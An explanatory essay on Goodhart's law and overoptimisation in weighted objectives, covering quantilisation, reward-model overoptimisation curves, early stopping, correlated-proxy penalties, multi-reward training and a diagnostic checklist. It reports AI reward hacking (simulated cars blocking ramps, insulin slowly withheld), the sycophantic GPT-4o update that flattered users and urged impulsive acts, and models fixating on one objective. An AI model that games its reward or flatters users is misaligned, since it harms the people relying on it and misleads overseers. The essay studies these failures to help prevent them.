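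A personal essay, *Principled Satisficing To Avoid Goodhart*, proposes treating joy as a measurement to consult after trying something, not as the thing to maximise. It gives the example of a man who decides that a taste for sugar evolved only to keep the body fuelled, so he lives on olive oil and vitamins. His cravings would be evidence that his theory had left something out, and he would be wrong to ignore them. Similarly, a clinic can take a patient's complaints as a sign that its formula leaves something out, even when every score in the formula is improving. The essay acknowledges that this doesn't answer what an agent with unlimited optimisation power should pursue.

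### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation as a safer alternative to maximising. It limits the agent using a base distribution of options that people already trust. The agent ranks the options by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. The formal definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also divides the probability fairly among options that tie at the cut-off.

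So no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 equally likely plans of care, and the plan with the highest score for relief uses a dangerous amount of sedation. A maximiser always picks that plan. If q is 10%, the agent chooses at random among the best 100 plans and picks the dangerous one 1% of the time. If q is 1%, it chooses among the best 10 and picks the dangerous one 10% of the time.

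Demski and Garrabrant compare this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. One can trust the heap without trusting any individual apple. They also ask where a trusted distribution would come from. A clinic could use the plans its doctors chose in the past, but if those doctors overprescribed, the agent will too. Somebody also has to choose the cut-off. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies quantilising agents whose reward may be wrong, leaves open how an agent could adjust the cut-off through experience.

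Quantilisation works well against rare disasters but less well against an omitted feature that gets worse across all the high-scoring options. In the two-feature example, suppose the base distribution consists of plans on the quarter-circle, with relief spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the agent ranks them by relief. The table gives the average outcome.

| Plans the agent picks from | Relief | Ability | True value |
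|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 5 | 7.85 | 12.85 |
| Top half | 7.5 | 6.14 | 13.64 |
| Top tenth | 9.5 | 2.94 | 12.44 |
| Top hundredth | 9.95 | 0.94 | 10.89 |
| Highest only | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Picking from the top half helps the patient, but picking from the top tenth is worse for him than ignoring the scores. The clinic can't use the pain scores to choose between these cut-offs, because relief improves all the way down the table.

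### Target ranges instead of maxima

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent that tries to bring the expected totals of several measures into a target region. A satisficer is the special case with one measure and a target that has no upper end.

This removes one cause of harm. A maximiser drives omitted features to their minimum because it can always use the resources this frees. An agent that has already reached its target doesn't need those resources, so it doesn't work against the omitted features, though it has no reason to protect them either.

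The benefit depends on modest targets. With three features, a target of 6 for both relief and ability uses 72 of the 100 units of resources, which leaves enough for 5.29 of contact with friends. A target of 7 for both uses 98 and leaves enough for only 1.41.

Targets for expected totals also don't limit how much the results vary. A clinic that asked for expected totals between 4 and 6 for both relief and ability could get a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which averages 5 of each.

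Simulations give some support for aiming below the maximum, but only when the proxy is poor. In one set, an agent shopped for a household without knowing exactly how much the household valued each good, and ranked possible budgets by estimated value. With moderate errors in the estimates, the top-ranked budget was the best choice on average. With much larger errors, true value rose until about the 95th percentile of the ranking and then fell sharply, so always choosing the 95th-percentile budget was better than always choosing the top one. An agent that knew how large its errors tended to be would probably have avoided this decline by allowing for them in its estimates.

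In another set of runs, an agent inferred a person's preferences from a noisy ranking of 20 examples. In about a quarter of 100 runs, the outcome it rated highest was actually among the worst fifth. Choosing at random would give this result in a fifth of runs, so the agent looks worse than chance, but a difference of about five runs in 100 could easily be luck.

All these limits can waste good opportunities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the benefits of limiting optimisation probably don't justify the drawbacks, because it restricts an agent's planning and execution everywhere, even where the proxy is sound. It also describes a more selective limit, which is to train an agent only on outcomes within a short period, so that training doesn't reward elaborate long-term schemes. This would work badly for the clinic unless someone also judged the later effects,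 because heavy sedation looks best in the first week.

How well a limit on relief works for the patient in the example depends on how much he has to lose. If he starts at (3, 8), stopping at a relief of 6 gives him 14 out of a maximum of 14.14 and keeps him from ending at 10. If he starts at (1, 0), in so much pain that he can do nothing he cares about, the same limit leaves him at 6, when even pursuing relief and ignoring everything else would have taken him to 10.

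## Testing a weighted objective in AI systems

Developers can train the same AI system repeatedly with different weights in its objective and measure the results at every stage, whereas a clinic can't repeat a patient's treatment in this way. Developers can therefore look for overoptimisation directly, and several research groups have done so.

### Training a language model on several scores

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the language models in its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text, then trains it to imitate good responses written by people or other models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct,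 helpful and safe, and whether users like it. According to OpenAI, the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the finished model's behavior.

Some of these signals come from a simple check, such as running a program to see whether it works. Others come from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which one they would prefer. Its score is a proxy for their judgement.

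In the running example, relief and ability correspond to two such scores, perhaps users' ratings and correctness. The limit on resources corresponds to the conflict that sometimes arises between these scores, since a user who is wrong may not like being told so. Contact with friends corresponds to any quality of the response that nobody scores.

### Keeping some measures out of training

The basic test has five steps.

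1. Choose some measures to keep out of the reward. One should track the same thing as a trained score in a different way, and another should cover something that the reward leaves out.
2. Save copies of the system at intervals during training and take every measure on each copy.
3. Plot the withheld measures against the trained reward.
4. Look for a turning point, where a withheld measure stops rising and begins to fall. Repeat the training a few times to check that the fall is not just noise.
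5. Train again with different weights and see whether the turning point moves or disappears.

The table applies this to the patient who starts with 5 of relief, 5 of ability and 6 of contact with friends. The reward is relief plus ability, and the clinic leaves contact with friends out of it. The agent raises relief and ability equally, and reduces contact only when it needs the resources.

| Trained reward, x + y | Withheld measure, z | True value, x + y + z |
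|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 11.31 | 6 | 17.31 |
| 12 | 5.29 | 17.29 |
| 13 | 3.94 | 16.94 |
| 14 | 1.41 | 15.41 |
| 14.14 | 0 | 14.14 |

The clinic can see only the first two columns. Contact begins to fall when the reward passes 11.31, but the true value keeps rising until the reward reaches 11.55, so a fall in a withheld measure doesn't by itself prove harm. The rate of the fall is more informative. Between rewards of 12 and 13, the patient loses 1.35 of contact for 1 unit of reward, and between 13 and 14 he loses 2.52. The clinic can ask him whether he would accept those trades.

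Changing the weights helps to identify the cause of a decline. It would restore an ability that collapsed only because relief had too much weight, but it can't restore contact with friends, which the function omits.

A withheld measure is a good check only while nobody optimises for it. A developer who tries fifty sets of weights and keeps the set that scores best on the withheld measure has partly selected for errors in that measure. It therefore makes sense to withhold a second measure for a final check.

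### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) drew curves of this kind for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons.

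They then optimised responses for the proxy's score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to produce responses with higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Two formulas fit the gold scores well. In both, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here a measure of how far the responses have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score is

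d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much good the early optimisation does, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). If a better proxy halves β without changing α, the developer can optimise twice as far before the curve turns down, and the maximum gain doubles. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

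Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score when they tested it with n up to 60,000. This is a smaller extrapolation than the values of n suggest, because the divergence grows slowly with n, from about 6 at n = 1,000 to about 10 at n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, so the harm did not come sooner in the larger model. This is mildly reassuring, but a comparison of two fairly small models is weak evidence about far more capable ones.

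Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to discourage the model from moving away from the original. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score for a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, where its effect was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

The divergence was also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning diverges much more than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, which is a good reason to use the trained reward as the horizontal axis in the test.

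The simplest regressional case, with independent bell-curve noise, can't explain the fall in the gold score. Either the errors were distributed differently or another mechanism was involved.

### A rule for stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside language models. They built many small simulated worlds, such as grids where an agent moves from square to square. For each, they drew a true reward at random, made ten proxies at varying distances from it, and trained agents on the proxies with increasing optimisation pressure. Across all settings, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

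That percentage depends on the worlds and proxies sampled, so it can't be used to predict how often a language model will overoptimise. It does show that a turning point is common but not inevitable.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall with geometry. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function points in some direction within it. An agent that starts inside the solid moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then slides along it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, the true reward rises until the agent hits the face, but may fall as the agent slides. The patient's path has the same shape, running from (3, 8) across to (6, 8) and then along the frontier.

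One stopping rule requires an estimate of θ, the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times what it would be if behaviour moved straight in the proxy's direction.

In the patient example, the proxy is relief alone, and the true value, relief plus ability, points 45° away from it. A short move along the frontier raises relief by y/10 of the distance moved, where y is the patient's ability, so under the rule the agent stops when y/10 falls below sin θ.

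| Assumed largest angle, θ | sin θ | The agent stops at | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.5 | (8.66, 5) | 13.66 |
| 45° | 0.71 | (7.07, 7.07) | 14.14 |
| 60° | 0.87 | (6, 8) | 14 |

The clinic can use this rule without knowing the true value, as long as it knows how far off the proxy could be. If it assumes too small an angle, the agent stops too late. A cautious assumption loses this patient very little, but the losses in the experiments were much larger. The rule prevented every fall in true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops the agent as soon as any true reward within the assumed angle could start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

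Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, where available. Applying the rule also requires knowing how often an agent takes each action in each situation. In large environments, developers would have to estimate this by sampling, which may take a lot of resources and be inaccurate.

### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

Reward hacking is AI researchers' term for a system scoring well on its reward but badly on what the designer wanted. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define this precisely by comparing the system with a base policy, an existing way of behaving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true reward than the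 base policy.

One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true aim is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. When humans drive, higher average speeds usually mean shorter journeys. But when the self-driving cars learn to maximise average speed, they block the ramps onto the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway moves faster, while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

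The comparison with a base policy, here the patient's present care, resembles Neth's actual proxy loss. Like that measure, the definition does not count missed gains.

The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is a penalty for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy, since the correlation may break down there. They measure the departure by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which grows quickly when a system makes rare situations common. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations, they prove that

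true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Quantilisation, which picks at random among the best-scoring options from a trusted set, illustrates this. Let r be 0.8 and let the proxy scores follow a bell curve. Picking from the top half gives a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.80, so the true gain must be at least 0.25. Picking from the top tenth gives a χ² of 9 and a proxy gain of 1.75, and the guarantee disappears. The true value could still rise, and would rise by 1.4 standard deviations if the true values and the scores together followed a bell curve. The guarantee is weak because it has to hold for every pattern of errors.

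The usual KL penalty compares a system's actions in each situation with those of the base policy, so it can miss small changes that add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, the true reward is the patient's health, but the proxy puts saving money on insulin first. A system can give slightly less insulin each time, so that each dose looks normal but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also compare how often each situation arises under each policy.

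The table gives the true reward for five tasks, where higher is better. The last column uses their χ² penalty on situations and actions together.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
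| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, pursuing the proxy did serious harm in all five tasks. The χ² penalty improved on the base policy in every task, and its advantage over the usual KL penalty was largest for blood glucose. For the language model, the results with the two penalties differed by only 0.13, which is less than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who couldn't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way and might do worse.

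The language model task follows Gao and colleagues in using a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The results confirm that pursuing the proxy can lower the larger model's score. But Laidlaw and colleagues did not train directly on the larger model, because they found that a system could exploit it too with enough optimisation. A reward model that stands in for the true reward is therefore only a better proxy, and measuring overoptimisation with one may miss harm that people would notice.

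### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May describes a problem with how reward signals were weighted. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

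Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it individually. An invented example shows how this can happen. Let a flattering response score 2 points lower than an honest one on the primary signal but 3 points higher on user feedback. If w is the weight on feedback and 1 − w the weight on the primary signal, flattery changes the reward by

3w − 2(1 − w) = 5w − 2

At w = 0.2, flattery loses 1 point. Suppose three changes each raise the effective weight on feedback by 0.1. Any one of them alone raises w to 0.3, where flattery still loses 0.5 points. All three together raise w to 0.5, where flattery gains 0.5 points, and testing each change separately would not reveal this.

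OpenAI tested the combined model with its standard evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new signal had trained the model to improve, so the trial was not an independent check. If users reward flattery, such a trial will favour a flattering model.

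Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had not explicitly asked them to look for it, and none of its evaluations before launch tracked it. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will measure sycophancy before launches and block a launch over such problems even when other measures look good.

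This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The company does not report retraining the model without the feedback signal, so it is uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from that signal. OpenAI also says that user memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases.

### Experiments with several rewards

A designer's weights may have much less influence on training than the formula suggests. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. GRPO adds up each response's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

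Adding rewards together before normalising them can erase differences between them. Suppose two responses are scored on two yes-or-no rewards. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the better response earns both. GDPO, an alternative proposed by Liu and colleagues, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 for earning one reward and 1.41 for earning both. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes the problem in the same way.

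*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, gives a further reason to normalise each reward separately. Under a plain sum, a reward that varies a lot can dominate the others even when the designer has given them substantial weight. But GDPO's separate normalisation also affects the weighting, because it penalises a failure more heavily when it is rare, which a designer may not want. In a group of 16, a response that breaks a yes-or-no rule scores nearly 4 standard deviations below the group's average on that rule if it is the only one to do so, but only about 1 below if half the group breaks it.

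In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a small model to use software tools, with one reward for correct use and another for the right format. Over five training runs, the model trained with GDPO had an average accuracy of 32.8% and used the right format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO.

Another experiment trained a model with 7 billion parameters on two competing rewards, one for solving a mathematics problem and one for keeping its response within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The length reward is much easier to earn. In training runs with a smaller model, it reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped.

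Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. This barely changed how often the larger model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They then changed the formula so that a response earned the length reward only if its answer was correct. The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with a weight of 1 on each reward.

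| | Correct answers | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the original length reward, both methods made the model less accurate than it was before training. With the conditional reward and GDPO, the model became slightly more accurate and still kept most responses short. The share of long responses also rose more steadily as the weight on length fell.

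The conditional reward works like a constraint, or like the rule that secures a certain level of relief before pursuing ability. It makes the order of priority clear, but someone still has to decide what counts as correct and where to set the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that constraints in general only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and their weights.

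A third experiment, on writing computer programs, is relevant to whether adding a reward reduces exploitation or moves it elsewhere. Liu and colleagues first trained a model to pass tests and keep its responses short. They then trained it again with an extra reward for programs that run without errors. In both cases they measured the share of programs with errors, which was a withheld measure in the first case because the training did not reward error-free programs. The table gives the results for GDPO on four sets of problems.

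| Problem set | Errors before training | Errors, withheld | Errors, rewarded | Tests passed, errors withheld | Tests passed, errors rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 32.9% | 23.5% | 18.8% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| CodeContests | 29.7% | 13.2% | 2.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% |
| Codeforces | 27.8% | 5.6% | 1.8% | 71.2% | 69.4% |
| Taco | 48.9% | 36.2% | 28.0% | 48.4% | 45.1% |

Errors fell even when the reward did not account for them, presumably because a program that crashes rarely passes its tests. Rewarding error-free programs reduced errors further but lowered the share of tests passed by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points. The share of responses over the length limit rose on two of the problem sets and fell on the other two.

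Penalizing errors in the reward reduced them as intended, but worsened results on the other trained measures. The experiment can't show whether the model also got worse at something outside the reward, such as writing programs that people can read, because all three reported measures were then part of the reward. Finding exploitation that has moved elsewhere would take a new measure withheld from training.

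### Whether language models keep several needs in balance

Even a well-designed function may fail to guide a system that runs for a long time. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. (Pihlakas also worked on SFELLA.) They gave the models simple tasks described in text, without training them, and reported the current state and reward after every step. Each model did each task 10 times, for 100 steps each time.

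One task was to keep a single quantity near a target while it drifted at random, and both models mostly managed this. Another task had two such quantities, and going too far above a target was as bad as falling below it. The models did not need to trade one quantity off against the other, but both models often began well and then pushed one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to one quantity, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target.

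Another task is closer to the patient's. The models divided up to 10 units a step between two goods with diminishing returns, so an even split was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided them fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave all 10 to the same good. It finished with 1,076 of that good and 154 of the other, when it could have had about 615 of each. Telling the models to balance the two goods helped a lot, but some runs still failed.

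Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates, but they say that failures were frequent and that some runs succeeded to the end. They present the paper as an illustration of how models fail, not as a ranking. With only 10 runs per task, any rates would be rough. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

The cause is also uncertain. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an online post about the same tests, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest that developers may train language models on plain weighted sums, which often favour concentrating on one objective. They did not test this hypothesis. They also suggest that the models copy their own recent actions, which fits some of the runs better. In one run, GPT-4o mini appeared to be continuing a number pattern more than pursuing a goal. It split the 10 units 5–5, then 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10,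 and stayed at 0–10 for the rest of the run.

If so, the failure came from something other than the utility function. The rewards in these tasks already had diminishing returns or penalties for excess, and a better formula would not have helped a model that had stopped responding to the rewards.

### A checklist of symptoms

The table gives the most likely cause of each symptom a developer or clinic might see. A symptom can have several causes, though. For example, a withheld measure may fall because it is itself a poor measure. Any diagnosis is therefore worth confirming by making the suggested change and repeating the test.

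| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A trained score rises, but another measure of the same thing does not | Wrong measure | Replace the score, or stop training before the two separate |
| A withheld measure falls whatever the weights are | Omitted value | Add it to the function, or protect the resources it depends on |
| One trained measure falls as another rises, and different weights reverse this | Wrong weight | Ask the people affected whether they would accept the trade |
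| Recording a measure in different units changes the result | Wrong weight, hidden in the units | Put the measures on scales with fixed end points |
| A tiny change in the weights moves the result from one extreme to the other | Wrong formula, if people would prefer a mixture | Use square roots or logarithms in place of a plain sum |
| Large changes in the weights do little, and the measure that matters most stays low | Wrong formula, with one measure much easier to raise than another | Count the easier measure only when the harder one is satisfactory |
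| Every score improves, but people who try the system feel that something is off | Omitted value, or tests that repeat the trained measures | Turn the complaint into a new withheld measure |
| The system balances its measures at first, then pursues only one | Possibly a system that has stopped following its function | Test longer runs, with and without a reminder to keep the balance |
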